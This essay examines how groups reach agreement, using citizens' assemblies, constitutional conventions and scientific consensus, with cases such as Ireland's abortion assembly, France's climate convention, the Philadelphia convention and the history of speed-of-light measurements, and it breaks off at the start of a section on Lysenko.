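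Fatigue skews membership a second time. Assembly participants are supposed to present their recommendations to parliament, but only a few keep turning up, and most of those are older, highly educated men.

The facilitator's replacement shows that separate bodies can check one another, at least when the steering is easy to notice. Saintraint is less hopeful about permanence, and points out that Belgium's permanent processes still rely heavily on political will.

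### How much governments adopt

The OECD's adoption figures cover only a small part of its collection, and they count whole processes, not single recommendations. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues followed individual proposals from 39 local processes held in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011. After excluding proposals whose fate was in serious doubt, they had usable information on 555. Local authorities carried out 36 per cent of these in full, changed or partly carried out about 32 per cent, and rejected or dropped about 32 per cent.

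Most authorities took some proposals and left others. Only four of the 39 processes saw everything carried out, and three saw nothing. Font and colleagues then estimated how particular features affected a proposal's chance of full adoption, with the other features held constant:

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
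| It challenges existing policy | 26% | 42% |
| It is expensive | 24% | 49% |
| Outside funding is available | 49% | 31% |
| The process had facilitators, consultants and good information | 45% | 24% |

Some of this is prudence rather than manipulation, as when a town declines to build a swimming pool it can't afford. The first two rows are more worrying, because they suggest that authorities mostly adopt what they already wanted. But the processes were participatory budgets, strategic plans and advisory councils, and a citizens' assembly might be harder or easier to ignore.

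Adoption rates also include recommendations that governments already planned to carry out. Pfeffer and his colleagues tried to exclude these from the results of the six climate assemblies. They used official documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys to judge what the government would have done about each recommendation without the assembly.

By this test, about one in three recommendations affected policy in France. Two of the other assemblies had minimal impact and three had none. Of the recommendations that did not affect policy, governments ignored or rejected about six in ten, and about four in ten added little to what was already planned. Those that did affect policy usually added to a plan or sped it up. The researchers found none that stopped a plan or fundamentally changed a government's position.

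*Do Climate Assemblies Make a Difference?* (Griessler and Stack, 2025) is more positive. It covers France, Ireland, Germany and Scotland, and finds effects on policy in three of them. At least one of those three must be Germany or Scotland, where Pfeffer found minimal impact at best. He set a stricter standard by asking what would have happened without the assemblies, which probably explains much of the difference. National results may also understate the influence of climate assemblies in general, because WRI's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* finds that they have more influence on local governments.

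### Ireland: what the assembly proposed and what people voted on

The Irish prime minister appoints the chair and the secretary of each assembly. Saintraint thinks this is in tension with the OECD's advice that organisers should be at arm's length from the government. But Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so voters sometimes accept or reject an assembly's recommendations themselves.

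Since 1983, Ireland's constitution had given a fetus the same right to life as its mother, which ruled out nearly all abortions. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, spent five weekends on the subject. Of the members who voted, 87 per cent opposed keeping the clause as it was, and 57 per cent wanted to replace it with one that let parliament make the law. 64 per cent said the law should allow abortion without restriction as to reason, though they disagreed about how late in pregnancy to allow it.

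A parliamentary committee then studied the report and recommended abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government published a bill along those lines before the May 2018 referendum, in which 66.4 per cent of voters approved the constitutional change.

A second assembly, on gender equality, reported in 2021. The government rewrote two of the assembly's constitutional proposals before putting them to referendums in March 2024.

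| Subject | What the assembly proposed | What the government put to voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Let parliament make the law | Essentially the same | 66.4% yes |
| Family | Protect family life, and not only in families based on marriage | Recognise families based on "durable relationships" | 67.7% no |
| Care | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community | The state "shall strive" to support care within families | 73.9% no |
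| Equality | Add an explicit guarantee of gender equality | Nothing | No vote |

The abortion vote is some evidence against heavy steering. Voters divided in about the same proportions as the members, after hearing months of campaigning from both sides that no chair controlled. If the organisers had steered the members to an unusual conclusion, the electorate would have been unlikely to agree. But voters weren't answering quite the same question as the members, and news of the assembly may have influenced them.

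Even here, politicians chose among the recommendations. About 80 per cent of the members wanted to allow abortion when a fetus had a serious abnormality that wasn't likely to be fatal. The committee rejected this ground, and the law that followed left it out.

Voters in the 2024 referendums were not offered the assembly's version, although the defeats are sometimes held against assemblies. The care amendment replaced the assembly's proposed obligation with an aspiration and left out care in the wider community, and some carers and disabled people campaigned against it for those reasons. Other opponents disliked the vagueness of "durable relationships" or saw no need for change. Nobody knows whether the original proposals would have passed. The government certainly steered the process by changing them, but it did so in public and voters rejected the result.

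### France: from 149 proposals to a law

The French convention grew out of the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018 over a fuel tax. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals, which lawyers helped them draft.

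Outsiders had access to the members during the convention. Rozencwajg and colleagues, whose research Elstub and Escobar discuss, found that this access helped make the convention legitimate and well known but could unduly influence the deliberation. Activists shaped some of the convention's policies. The members left out a carbon tax, an obvious option for cutting emissions, but they may have done so without outside pressure, given how the convention had come about.

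Macron accepted 146 proposals within days and refused three: a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministries and parliament did most of the filtering later, when they turned the accepted proposals into legislation, chiefly the Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021.

| The convention's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes under 4 hours | Parliament set the limit at 2½ hours |
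| Penalise cars heavier than 1,400 kg | The penalty started at 1,800 kg |
| Make owners renovate inefficient homes by 2040 | Parliament banned renting out the worst homes, in stages |
| Make ecocide a serious crime | Parliament created a lesser offence |
| Put climate protection in Article 1 of the constitution | The two houses disagreed on the wording, and the referendum never took place |

In February 2021, before parliament had finished, the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

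In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) reach a more favourable verdict, finding that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations and another 51 per cent in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulations and responded better to detailed proposals. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the study, and its head, Laurence Tubiana, had co-chaired the committee that ran the convention, so the sponsor had some interest in a good result.

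The figures are nonetheless compatible with the members' disappointment and with Pfeffer's estimate. A flight ban that starts at 2½ hours counts as a modified success, though it spares many of the routes the members wanted to close. And if 71 per cent of the proposals were at least partly implemented but only a third affected policy, then more than half of the implemented ones made no difference. (This is a rough sum, because the two studies may have divided up the proposals differently.)

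France was still by far the most successful of Pfeffer's six cases. He attributes this mainly to Macron's public promise, which journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians could hold him to. Elsewhere the political backing was weak or divided. Germany's assembly was a civil-society project with no formal link to government, and Austria's governing coalition quarrelled over its assembly. The quality of an assembly's design seems to have mattered less than whether somebody powerful wanted it to succeed.

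### Why few people have tried to capture an assembly

Defenders of assemblies can reasonably answer many of these worries. Irish organisers use an expert advisory group and, more recently, a second group made up of people with direct experience of the subject. They have also become more open about their decisions. Civil servants, asked about their role by Saintraint and a colleague, replied that the country already trusts them to run its core institutions. Publishing the papers and presentations protects against slanted evidence by letting critics look for it, although a missing argument is harder to spot than a bad one.

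Defenders can also say that nobody seems to have documented a bribe, a threat or a promised job aimed at assembly members. That is a good record, but most assemblies could only give advice, and sceptics such as Landa and Pevnick expect lobbyists to ignore bodies with so little power. The French convention fits this explanation, since it had the strongest mandate of the six climate assemblies and outsiders made an effort to influence it.

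Industry groups also had the easier option of waiting. Pfeffer finds that proposals often become weaker later in the policy process, as lobbyists exert their power. A company that dislikes a recommendation doesn't need to persuade the 150 assembly members if it can lobby the ministry that will write the bill. If an assembly's decisions were binding, the company would lose that second chance and would have to try to influence the members, the experts or the staff.

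## What happens in constitutional conventions

Constitutional conventions are the best available test of whether good arguments can win when the stakes are high. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, they decide who may hold power and how hard it will be to remove them, which gives powerful people a strong reason to interfere. Conventions also often work for months or years, and their members write rules they hope will bind future generations.

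In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) observes that countries nearly always write constitutions in a crisis, such as a lost war or the fall of a dictatorship. Calmer conditions would suit the task better, but without a crisis people rarely have the will to settle their differences. Constitutional reform stalled in Canada after 1982 and in Poland after 1992 because nothing urgent depended on it. Sweden did replace its constitution calmly in 1974, after two parliamentary commissions and almost two decades of work. Elster suspects that people with unlimited time may never agree, whereas optimists about deliberation want to give people as much time as they need.

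### Arguing and bargaining

The political theorist Jon Elster divides what delegates say to one another into arguing and bargaining. A delegate who says that a second chamber would prevent hasty laws is arguing, while one who says that his state will leave unless it gets an equal vote is bargaining. Damele explains in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* that Elster judges arguments by their validity, and threats and promises by their credibility.

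At the 1787 convention in Philadelphia, delegates from small and large states threatened each other. On 30 June Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Five days later Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied that the sword would unite the country if persuasion didn't, and that "the Gallows & Halter will finish the work". Both sides later recast their threats as warnings about what might happen regardless of their own actions. The small states got equal votes in the Senate.

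The delegates also argued about principle. Elbridge Gerry wanted to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outvote the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman replied that the delegates' own grandchildren might live in the West. George Mason said that new states deserved equal treatment even if this hurt the old ones. The convention narrowly rejected Gerry's limit. Southern delegates expected the West to take their side, so they had a reason to vote against the limit even if they didn't accept Mason's principle.

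The Philadelphia convention met in secret, and James Madison later said that, as a result, "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he stopped believing them. The French assembly of 1789–91 debated in front of spectators, and its radicals insisted on roll-call votes so that they could circulate their opponents' names in Paris. Elster thinks that fear of the crowd was a major reason the assembly rejected a second chamber and an absolute royal veto, and that many members voted against their convictions.

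According to Elster, delegates bargain more in private because they have less need to pretend that their proposals serve everyone. But when they do argue, they argue better, because they can change their minds without embarrassment. Publicity makes open bargaining shameful and encourages grandstanding. Its one advantage is what Elster calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy: a selfish delegate who has to talk about the common good may have to make concessions to it. This works only if some listeners really care about the common good, since otherwise nobody would gain by appealing to it.

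The two assemblies differed in much more than secrecy. The French assembly was far larger, and it had hungry crowds and, in July 1789, royal troops nearby. Elster's advice to hold committee meetings in private and full sessions in public is sensible, but comparing only two such different assemblies can't show how much secrecy contributed.

The political scientist William Riker found a majority cycle, like the one in the airport example, among three ways the Philadelphia convention considered for choosing a president: separate votes in the two houses of Congress, a joint vote of both houses, or electors allotted to the states by population. No option could beat both of the others. In Riker's account, the cycle blocked the plan for proportional electors and prepared the way for a compromise that gave small states more than their proportional share. Better arguments might have broken the cycle,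 but the delegates resolved it by bargaining.

### Whether anyone controls the delegates

The Continental Congress told the Philadelphia delegates to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution instead. They sent it to special state conventions rather than the state legislatures, and declared that approval by nine of the thirteen states would be enough, though the Articles required all thirteen. In Paris, many members of the assembly ignored their constituents' instructions to support an absolute royal veto and to vote separately as clergy, nobles and commoners.

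A mandate is an unreliable way to capture a convention or to keep it honest. A country calls a convention because it thinks its present institutions have failed, so the delegates can easily find reasons to disobey those institutions.

The delegates' own interests are harder to escape. The historian Charles Beard argued in 1913 that the Philadelphia framers had mainly protected their own investments. Elster writes that few people would now defend this thesis, but he cites Robert McGuire's 1988 statistical analysis, which suggests that economic interests explain some of the votes. The convention recorded votes by state, so researchers have to infer many of the individual delegates' votes. A delegate who owned slaves also usually represented other slaveholders, so his own interests are hard to separate from theirs.

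Elster first called personal interest a marginal factor in constitution-making generally. In a later chapter, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he stresses that many framers in Philadelphia and Paris had much to gain or lose, and that nobody tried to exclude such people. Morris claimed he had avoided buying public debt because the new constitution would affect its value.

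Delegates also tend to favour the institutions they belong to. After 1989, ordinary parliaments wrote the new constitutions of Eastern Europe. Elster found that parliaments with two chambers, in Poland and Romania, created parliaments with two chambers, while single-chamber parliaments in Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria created single-chamber ones. This is a neat case of path dependence, since it is unlikely that each country simply discovered that its existing arrangement was best. The Czech Republic was the exception, and people widely saw its new Senate as a bribe. Czech members of the federal parliament would get seats there if they voted to abolish the federation. (They did, and the Czech framers then failed to hold elections to the Senate for years.)

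Delegates sometimes act against their own interests. In 1990 Václav Havel's movement could have swept Czechoslovakia's first free election under a majority system, but it chose proportional representation so that its rivals, including the Communists, would have a voice. The French assembly barred its own members from the next legislature. Elster treats both decisions as victories of reason over interest. Good motives don't guarantee good results, though, and he reports that the Communists Havel had let in set about wrecking the constitution.

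### How long constitutions last

A convention's work could still be impressive if later generations kept it. By 2007, a project led by the political scientist Zachary Elkins and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg had identified about 760 national constitutions since 1789. *well constituted constitutions* (2007), from the University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, gives their average lifespan as 16 years overall, about 10 in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America.

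The median lifespan of a constitution is less certain. According to a summary of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's book *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, half last more than 19 years, but an early paper from the same project gave a median of only eight. Constitutions still in force complicate the calculation because nobody knows when they will end. Researchers who count only those that have ended, or treat the rest as if they ended today, will underestimate lifespans.

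A constitution's short life also doesn't prove that people changed their minds about much. The Dominican Republic has had 35 constitutions in 200 years, many of them nearly the same. Elkins and his colleagues found that a new constitution typically covers 81 per cent of the same topics as the old one. Mexico has kept its 1917 constitution but amended it almost beyond recognition. So how often countries replace their constitutions is at best a rough guide to how often they reject the values in them.

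*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) treats ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and finds that wars and other crises also do damage. Bad arguments do not seem to be the usual reason constitutions end, and one that ends in a coup may have been excellent.

### What voters approve

Voters nearly always say yes to a new constitution. Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, collected 644 national votes on constitutional questions up to 2016:

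| Proposal | Approved | Rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution | 168 | 11 | 94% |
| Amendment | 277 | 174 | 61% |

(The table leaves out some votes that offered more than two options.)

Voters are unlikely to find a whole constitution more convincing than a single clause. Elkins and Hudson suggest that few people can weigh a document of 10,000 words or more, so many approve the whole document. Leaders also choose when to hold a referendum. In 68 cases the old constitution required a referendum even for an amendment, yet in half of them leaders introduced a new constitution without one. Many of the most lopsided results come from countries where the official count is doubtful. The 94 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that conventions usually reach conclusions that informed citizens would endorse.

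Five of the 11 rejections came in compulsory referendums. In four others (Uruguay, Seychelles, Albania and Zimbabwe), an ambitious leader or an authoritarian regime apparently expected to win and misjudged the public. So a referendum can stop a captured convention, but it has rarely done so.

### Whether public participation helps

In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) asked whether countries become more democratic when the public helps make the constitution. They studied 138 constitutions adopted in 118 countries between 1974 and 2011. They gave each constitution 0, 1 or 2 points for openness at each of three stages (drafting, debate and ratification), for a total of 0 to 6. They then compared these totals with the countries' later scores on Polity, an index that runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic).

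Each extra point of openness was associated with a Polity score about 1.2 points higher in the first three years and 1.7 points higher in years four to six, after controlling for factors such as income, foreign aid and the earlier level of democracy. By this estimate, a country with a fully open process would score 7 to 10 points higher than one whose rulers decreed the text. When the researchers separated the three stages, only open drafting had a consistent effect, and a final referendum didn't seem to make up for closed drafting.

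These findings should be treated with caution because missing data reduced the main analyses to between 63 and 78 cases, and only 17 of all the constitutions had fully open drafting. The choice of index also matters, because democracy rose after 73 of the 138 constitutions according to Polity but after only 51 according to another measure. Countries that are already becoming freer are also more likely to let the public take part in drafting. The researchers tried to correct for this by using earlier general strikes to predict openness, which assumes that strikes affect democracy only through the way the constitution is made. That seems doubtful, since strikes can also bring down governments.

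The most serious objection is that drafting could count as open to participation merely because voters had freely elected the drafters, as Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018) point out in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*. Bulgaria's 1991 constitution, for example, came from an elected assembly that never consulted the public directly. The benefit might therefore come from including rival politicians in the drafting.

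Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer's data cover 131 constitutions that were adopted or mostly used under democracy between 1900 and 2015. In 71 of them, at least two independent parties or groups had to cooperate to approve the text. The published version of the study (2021) concludes that agreements among rivals strengthen the protections of liberal democracy, but mostly in the short term, because a government can break its promises once the other side is too weak to object.

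Two of the earlier researchers have since moved toward this view. In *Being There Is Half the Battle*, Eisenstadt and Maboudi (2019) examined 195 constitutions and found that including the main groups mattered more than how many people took part. They give Tunisia's 2014 constitution as an example of high inclusion and low participation that improved democracy. The improvement was short-lived, as President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the constitution the following year.

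### Four countries

Recent attempts in four countries show how much depends on whether rivals need each other's votes.

| Body | Balance of power | Vote on the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, August to November 1999 | Hugo Chávez's supporters held more than 120 of 131 seats | 72% yes, December 1999 | Adopted |
| Iceland, April to July 2011 | 25 members, without party lists | 67% yes in an advisory vote, October 2012 | Parliament never enacted it |
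| Chile, July 2021 to July 2022 | The right held 37 of 155 seats, too few to block anything | 62% no, September 2022 | Rejected |
| Chile, June to November 2023 | The right won 34 of 51 seats, enough to pass anything | 56% no, December 2023 | Rejected |
| South Africa, May 1994 to December 1996 | The African National Congress (ANC) held 312 of 490 seats but needed 327 | 421 to 2 in the assembly, May 1996 | In force since February 1997 |

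Venezuela is the clearest case of capture. President Chávez called the assembly and set its election rules, which gave his supporters more than nine-tenths of the seats on a much smaller majority of the vote. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer classify the process as lacking institutional checks, yet the public participated extensively through consultations and referendums before and after the drafting. The new constitution lengthened the president's term and allowed immediate re-election, and in 2009 Chávez won another referendum that removed term limits.

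Iceland's council approved its draft constitution unanimously, and two-thirds of those who voted in a referendum wanted to use it as the basis for a new constitution. But only parliament could enact it, and the draft would have reduced the electoral advantage of rural districts and declared natural resources public property. Parliament broke up for the 2013 election without a final vote, and a new government shelved the plan. The framers in Philadelphia had avoided this danger by having state conventions, rather than state legislatures, ratify their draft.

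Chile comes closest to a repeated trial, because two bodies drafted constitutions there in turn, and each draft reflected the political leaning its drafters started with. In 2020, 78 per cent of voters voted for a new constitution. The first convention, which had a left-leaning majority, proposed a right to abortion and a "plurinational" state that recognised indigenous nations. Before the referendum on that draft, International IDEA noted that polls suggested voters would reject it, despite wide participation and a diverse, elected group of drafters. The second body, which had a right-wing majority, proposed wording on unborn life that critics thought would endanger even Chile's limited abortion rights.

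The two attempts weren't independent, since the second followed the first one's defeat and started from a draft by experts Congress had appointed. The electorate also changed. Only about 43 per cent of voters took part in choosing the first convention, but about 86 per cent voted on its draft, because that vote was compulsory. Even so, the double rejection was very unusual. If every new constitution had the 6 per cent chance of failure in Elkins and Hudson's count, a country would reject two in a row about once in 265 tries. Chile kept the constitution inherited from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, heavily amended.

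In South Africa the parties agreed on 34 binding principles before the 1994 election, and a new Constitutional Court had to check the final text against them. Both sides had good reason to settle. The ANC was 15 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Refusing to cooperate was risky for its rivals, because the ANC could eventually have tried a referendum that required 60 per cent, and it had just won almost 63 per cent of the vote. The Inkatha Freedom Party boycotted the assembly, and the court sent the first text back for changes, but the constitution has outlasted the balance of power that produced it. In 2004 the ANC won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament but did not change the constitution's main features.

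### A deal about values

South Africa's negotiators couldn't agree on the death penalty, so they settled for agreeing on who should decide, which is much easier. They wrote a right to life into the interim constitution without saying whether it ruled out executions, and left the question to the Constitutional Court, which abolished the death penalty in 1995.

Italy's framers did something similar in 1946–47. Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to make marriage indissoluble, and Communists, Socialists and some liberals didn't. Damele describes how Aldo Moro and the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti settled on calling the family a "natural society", a phrase each side could read in its own way. Damele calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", Cass Sunstein's term for people accepting the same outcome for different reasons. The final text left out indissolubility, and Italy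 legalised divorce in 1970. The Christian Democrats kept working with the Communists on the constitution even after expelling them from the government.

In Elster's account, a small majority in Spain imposed its secular, left-wing principles in the 1931 constitution, and civil war followed within five years. In 1978 the parties met in private committees and traded concessions on the Church, regional autonomy and economic policy. The constitution they agreed on is still in force.

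The durable constitutions in these examples all came from rivals who needed one another's consent and could leave some questions open, though such a pattern is easy to find when one starts with constitutions that survived. Germany's Weimar assembly of 1919 had no single-party majority either, and its constitution collapsed after 14 years. Deals can also unravel while a convention is still sitting, because delegates who will soon disband have little fear of retaliation. Elster (2015) notes that Philadelphia's framers agreed in the Great Compromise to give the lower house the exclusive right to issue money bills, then went back on that part of the deal.

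Constitutional conventions are much better evidence that long deliberation leads people to agree on procedures than that it leads them to share values. People with opposed values can sometimes agree on rules for living together, and those rules can last for generations.

A bargain also protects only people who have something to bargain with. The delegates in Philadelphia barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and counted three-fifths of the enslaved population in allotting House seats. Slave states and trading states both accepted the deal. The enslaved people had no delegates and no way to threaten a walkout, and the constitution left slavery in place until a civil war ended it. Future generations are in a similar position at every convention, since they will live under its rules but can't send anyone to negotiate.

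## How scientists and philosophers agree or fail to agree over decades

Delegates to a convention stop deliberating when they finish the text, but physicists and philosophers can argue about one question for a century. Both groups train for years and publish their reasons, so they come closer to ideal deliberation than most assemblies do. Physicists can also discover by experiment that they were all wrong, while philosophers can rarely test their views this way.

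### How physicists agreed on the wrong speed of light

Physical constants, such as the speed of light and the charge of the electron, should be an easy case for convergence. Physicists are all measuring the same thing, and they publish each value with an estimate of its error, so anyone can check later whether those estimates were accurate.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, using the error stated with the old result. If the stated errors were right, this would happen about 2 per cent of the time. In *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) summarise the actual rate as about 10 to 40 per cent. The rate was lower, at 7 per cent, among 306 estimates of particle properties.

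So physicists did converge as their instruments improved, but along the way they were much too sure of themselves. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. The speed of light is a more worrying case, because several groups made the same mistake together. Its value today is 299,792.458 km/s by definition. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, traces how physicists got there:

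| Source of the value | Speed and stated error (km/s) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | −18 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | −21 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | −21 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | −16 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | −16 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | +1 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0 |
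| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 0 |

Raymond Birge, the physicist who recommended the 1942 value, looked back on the episode in 1957. Eight results by six investigators using four different methods had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors predicted, and all were wrong in the same direction. Birge's explanation was that any precise experiment gives odd results at first, so the experimenter looks for sources of error until the answer is close to the accepted one, and then stops looking.

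This can happen without anyone cheating. Each correction may be sound, and the bias comes only from deciding when to stop looking for more. Birge may have contributed to the bias himself. He got the error of ± 6 in the first row by separating the "good" observations from the "bad" ones. With all the data included, the standard deviation is 13.3, and today's value is less than one and a half standard deviations away.

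The correction to the official speed of light came partly from people who had no interest in the debate. During the Second World War, British engineers guiding bombers by radar got wrong distances when they used the official value and better ones when they used a higher figure. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, checked his equipment and calculations for errors before he considered that the constant might be wrong. New laboratory methods also gave a higher value, and by 1953 the standard review of the constants had dropped every value from before Aslakson's.

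Physicists still tend to follow one another. *Not Normal* (Bailey 2017) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. Among pairs of measurements of seven famous constants, 7.8 per cent differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If errors were normally distributed, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by that much. Physics results published close together in time also agreed better than those published far apart, but medical results showed no such pattern.

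Bailey also looked at exercises in which many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Twelve per cent of pairs of results disagreed by more than five times their uncertainty, compared with 2.4 per cent in particle physics. The laboratories were measuring very different things from particle physicists, such as contaminants in food, so their ignorance of the expected answer may not explain the whole gap. But he thinks particle physicists, too, would disagree more if they didn't know what to expect.

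Some physicists now hide their results from themselves while they work. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the American standards institute repeated a French measurement of the strength of gravity with the same apparatus. The team used a secret number to conceal the answer until it had finished its adjustments. The result was between 0.02 and 0.03 per cent lower than the French one, a gap at least seven times the new measurement's stated uncertainty. Stephan Schlamminger told The Debrief that nobody had repeated such an experiment before. The team also discovered a disturbance caused by tiny temperature differences and leftover gas in the vacuum chamber, but it can't tell how much this affected the French result.

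Measurements in nuclear and particle physics still improve over the long run. Their stated uncertainty typically halves about every 15 years, and a new measurement is usually more precise than the best earlier one. Few people would expect 15 years of debate about justice to reduce uncertainty as much.

### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The committee had two main climate models to work from, one giving about 2°C and the other about 4°C. According to Syukuro Manabe, who built the first, Charney simply allowed half a degree of error on either side.

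This range changed little over the following decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, repeated it in 1990, 1995 and 2001, raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007, and returned it to 1.5 in 2013. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998) that scientists had kept the range as an anchor while the evidence behind it changed, partly because governments needed a stable basis for negotiation.

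In 2021 the IPCC finally narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, with a best estimate of 3. The main advance was to combine separate kinds of evidence. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) combined the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming recorded since the nineteenth century, and traces of ancient climates, including the last ice age. Better models weren't enough, since the newest ones gave a wider spread of estimates than earlier ones, from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees.

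Each of these three kinds of evidence alone is compatible with a wide range of sensitivities, but they have different weaknesses. For the sensitivity to be 5 degrees, all three would have to be wrong in the same direction for unrelated reasons. If three independent estimates each have an error of 1.5 degrees either way, the error of their average is 1.5/√3, or about 0.9 degrees. A range 3 degrees wide would shrink to about 1.7, which is close to what happened, although the real estimates overlap and aren't equally good.

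Researchers also found that estimates of sensitivity based on recorded warming had kept the lower end too low, because the oceans had been warming in an unusual pattern that temporarily held temperatures down. Not everyone accepts the new range. In 2023, James Hansen, whose model gave about 4 degrees in 1979, and his colleagues argued for about 4.8.

The middle of Charney's range was 3 degrees, the same as the best estimate 42 years later. That consensus had looked suspiciously fixed but was roughly right at its centre, whereas the consensus on the speed of light, which had looked much more impressive, was wrong. Nobody could have worked out which consensus was right from how closely the experts agreed.

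### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in American medical research. From 12,935 eminent life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used a library algorithm to find articles on the same subjects as each scientist's recent papers, which gave them 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

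After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Because the former co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, total output rose by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is imprecise. Research grants followed the same pattern. The effects grew over time. There was no sign of them before the death, so the subfields probably weren't already changing.

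Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield. They drew on different earlier work and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep newcomers out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge these scientists. After a scientist's death, however, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the scientist's close collaborators held positions with such influence.

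This is good evidence of path dependence in what scientists study, because a scientist's death has no bearing on which research directions are worth pursuing. It's weaker evidence about what scientists believe, because a subfield can neglect a promising idea for years without accepting a false one, and a highly cited paper isn't always right. Earlier studies of the major theory changes Planck had in mind found little evidence that older scientists were slower to accept the new view. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their result to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

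### Companies that pay for their own trials

Drug research provides many comparable cases with and without an interested party in control, which most deliberation does not. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled these comparisons in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to report that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent trials report that a product works, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would.

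Sponsored trials did as well as other trials on most standard checks of method, and better on concealing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come mostly from choices those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose, and which results to publish. A company that makes these choices has much the same power over the outcome as a government that writes an assembly's question.

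The innocent explanation, that companies pay for trials only when they already expect the drug to work, can't account for everything. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Stephan Heres and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another and found that 90 per cent of the sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug.

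Outsiders could expose some of the bias because American companies have to report their trials to a regulator. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. Of the trials in the journals, 94 per cent appeared positive, whereas the regulator had judged only 51 per cent of all 74 positive. Most of the unfavourable trials were either unpublished or published with a favourable interpretation.

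Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials paid for by the US government. 17 of the 30 published before 2000, when public registration began, found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Better existing treatments may have made new ones look less impressive, but the fall is very large. The fall also suggests that researchers can bias their own results without a company's involvement.

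### How Lysenko captured Soviet genetics

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genes and claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. His promises of quick improvements in Soviet harvests pleased Stalin. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist and by then Lysenko's chief opponent. Vavilov died in prison in 1943.

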